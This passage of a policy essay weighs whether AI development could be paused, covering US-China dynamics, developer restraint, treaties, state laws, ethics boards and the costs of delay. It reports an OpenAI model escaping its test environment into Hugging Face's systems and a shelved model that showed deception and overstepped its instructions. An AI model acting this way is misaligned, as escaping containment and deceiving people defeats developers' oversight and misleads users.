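One condition of the plan may already be failing because AI is helping to develop AI. Restrictions on human researchers would matter less if machines could do their work. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) writes for OpenAI that AI agents can do some research tasks that would take skilled people several days, but that fully autonomous improvement is not happening yet.

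An agreement between the United States and China would also face the problem that defeated the Baruch Plan for nuclear weapons. A limit on training would preserve the lead of whichever country was ahead when it began, so the country behind might prefer to catch up first. The gap in AI is smaller than the gap in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb. This could make a freeze seem fairer, but it also means either side could be overtaken sooner.

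### What developers have held back

AI companies have already held back some models and some training. According to Miotti, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from wide release in April 2026 because it could carry out cyberattacks. After Anthropic released a limited version called Fable 5, the US government barred foreigners from using either model, which forced the company to disable both. By November, newer versions of both had appeared, as Zvi Mowshowitz describes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

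OpenAI went further in August, pausing internal work that fell short of stricter security rules because it said it could not rule out that its forthcoming Astra model had "critical" cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also attributes the pause to an incident in which an OpenAI model got out of its test environment during a security test and into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). It still launched GPT-6 Astra in September.

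On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that tests had found high levels of deception and that the model tended to go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had expected a major improvement, especially on tasks done without human help (Gangwar 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November (Mowshowitz 2026, *AI #195*).

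This was real restraint, because OpenAI gave up a product it had already paid to develop, at a time of intense competition. It was also brief, since the successor to GPT-6.1 was released no more than two months after GPT-6.1's planned release date. It isn't clear that concern for others was the only motive. Customers do not want an assistant that deceives them, and Erdil and Besiroglu point out that companies have selfish reasons not to deploy systems they cannot rely on. The episode shows that a leading developer can pause at all, which is the weakest of the three claims. It provides little evidence about whether one would stop for years, or while its competitors continued.

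OpenAI learned about these faults by testing an advanced model, which supports Belrose's argument that safety research needs access to stronger models. But she also wrote in 2023 that researchers could already align GPT-4 quite well and that safety research was making great strides. Three years later, a leading company still could not make a new model reliably honest by its release date.

### Treaties, declarations and laws

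In the autumn of 2025, leading AI scientists and political figures signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than humans. The signatories included former US national security adviser Susan Rice, former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, and Mike Mullen, once the most senior US military officer. Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, reports that more than 150 British and Canadian lawmakers have also called for binding limits. He proposes a treaty whose members would ban superintelligence at home and use export controls, sanctions and intelligence work to deter anyone outside the treaty from building it.

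Jerry Kaplan, who teaches about AI at Stanford, replies in Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* that no clear test separates superintelligence from present systems, so he thinks the only effective ban would stop all related research and withdraw the most advanced systems. He also objects that satellite images cannot distinguish a data centre that trains AI from one that processes shopping orders or streams films.

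A limit on training computation partly answers both objections. Officials can measure computation without defining superintelligence, just as they can enforce a speed limit without deciding exactly when driving becomes dangerous. Inspectors who track specialised chips also have more evidence than the outside of a building provides. Kaplan's objection remains strong in the longer term, because any fixed limit will eventually permit dangerous models or require governments to restrict much harmless work. He also believes computers have no goals of their own, and would prefer to regulate how people use them. Someone who agrees with him has little reason to want a pause, even if one is feasible.

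Governments have agreed to much less than a ban. On 9 November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share warnings about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Because the agreement leaves out the two leading countries, it is weak evidence that a pause could cover every serious developer.

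American states have passed binding AI laws, but none of them stops development. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). That is at most 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue, so the law relies mainly on publicity and on companies' wish to stay on good terms with regulators. Illinois goes further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

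These laws could still make a later pause easier, because governments would learn what companies are building and companies would get used to outside scrutiny. The laws have already influenced what companies publish. In May, for example, OpenAI (2026) issued a governance framework that explains how its practices fit California's law and a European code.

OpenAI now supports all three state laws and calls for mandatory national rules. Lehane also wants international standards for when development should slow or stop. A company can benefit from such rules because it loses less ground by being cautious when its rivals are bound too. OpenAI's support is therefore believable, though it would be more convincing if it extended to a rule that would stop one of OpenAI's own models.

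### Whether ethics boards would slow AI

Korzekwa suggests considering review boards for AI like those that review medical research. Developers might need a board's approval for every training run above a certain size, or for every release of a new model.

Leading AI companies already have internal reviewers, but they have less power than a medical board, which can refuse a study however much the hospital wants it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes a Safety Advisory Group that recommends safeguards. The company's leaders can approve or reject its recommendations, and a committee of the board of directors provides oversight. The state audits will bring in outsiders, who can criticize a company's decisions but not veto them.

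Even a review board with a veto would probably slow AI less than ethics review is said to have slowed challenge trials. No ethics board is known to have refused a COVID-19 challenge trial, and the companies that held back had little to gain from one. AI developers have far more to gain and would appeal, lobby, or move work to places without a board. If they could choose and pay their own reviewers, they might favour lenient ones. Two of the California bills that Lehane endorses address this problem by setting up a way to designate qualified independent assessors and by requiring AI auditors to be independent.

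Review could still cause significant delay. The special committee approved the British COVID-19 trial less than four months after the government announced funding for it. A similar review of GPT-6.1 Astra, if it had begun the day OpenAI shelved the model, might have lasted until January 2027, two months after its successor came out. Boards would therefore have to work much faster, or developers would have to release models less often.

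Asymmetric blame might make AI boards too cautious about some dangers and not cautious enough about others. Reviewers would fear blame if a model they had approved helped someone steal money or make a weapon, but if a model caused human extinction, nobody would be left to blame them. They might focus mostly on familiar, visible harms, as medical boards do, unless the law required them to also consider unlikely catastrophes.

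An AI pause could mean giving up large benefits. Kaplan expects AI to speed up vaccine design and prevent most car accidents, and researchers across Stanford tell him it is already transforming their fields. Belrose worries that safety research would need official approval, which would slow it as the FDA slows medical research. *Can a technology really be stopped?* supports a ban, but it also argues that the FDA causes more deaths than it prevents and that American rules essentially destroyed the nuclear industry. It would exempt sufficiently narrow, properly supervised medical AI from the ban.

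Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how much it reduces the risk. Suppose that waiting a year for more powerful AI costs the world a tenth of a year's output, and that a catastrophe would cost fifty years' output. The delay is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.2 percentage points. If waiting costs a whole year's output, it has to reduce the chance by more than 2 points. Nobody knows how to measure this reduction, so people who agree about the value of AI can still disagree about the delay. A year's delay might easily be worth it if researchers spent the time finding and fixing faults, but not if the year went to paperwork.

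A pause of decades would have to meet a higher standard, because the harm from delay continues while the safety gains may shrink. Alexander estimates about a 20% chance that AI destroys the world, but at least a 50% chance that without AI people will be dead or in severe decline within a century. He therefore favours short, carefully designed pauses. Heninger finds the 50% figure far too pessimistic. He cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who estimates the risk of an existential catastrophe from engineered diseases at about one in 30 over the next century. If Heninger is right, people can wait much longer for AI.

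Rules can also outlast their reasons, as the American restriction on strep A vaccines did. A law that limited AI training could guard against this by expiring unless legislators renewed it, as Congress must do each year with its restriction on embryo editing. But an expiry date would give AI companies a regular chance to lobby against renewal.
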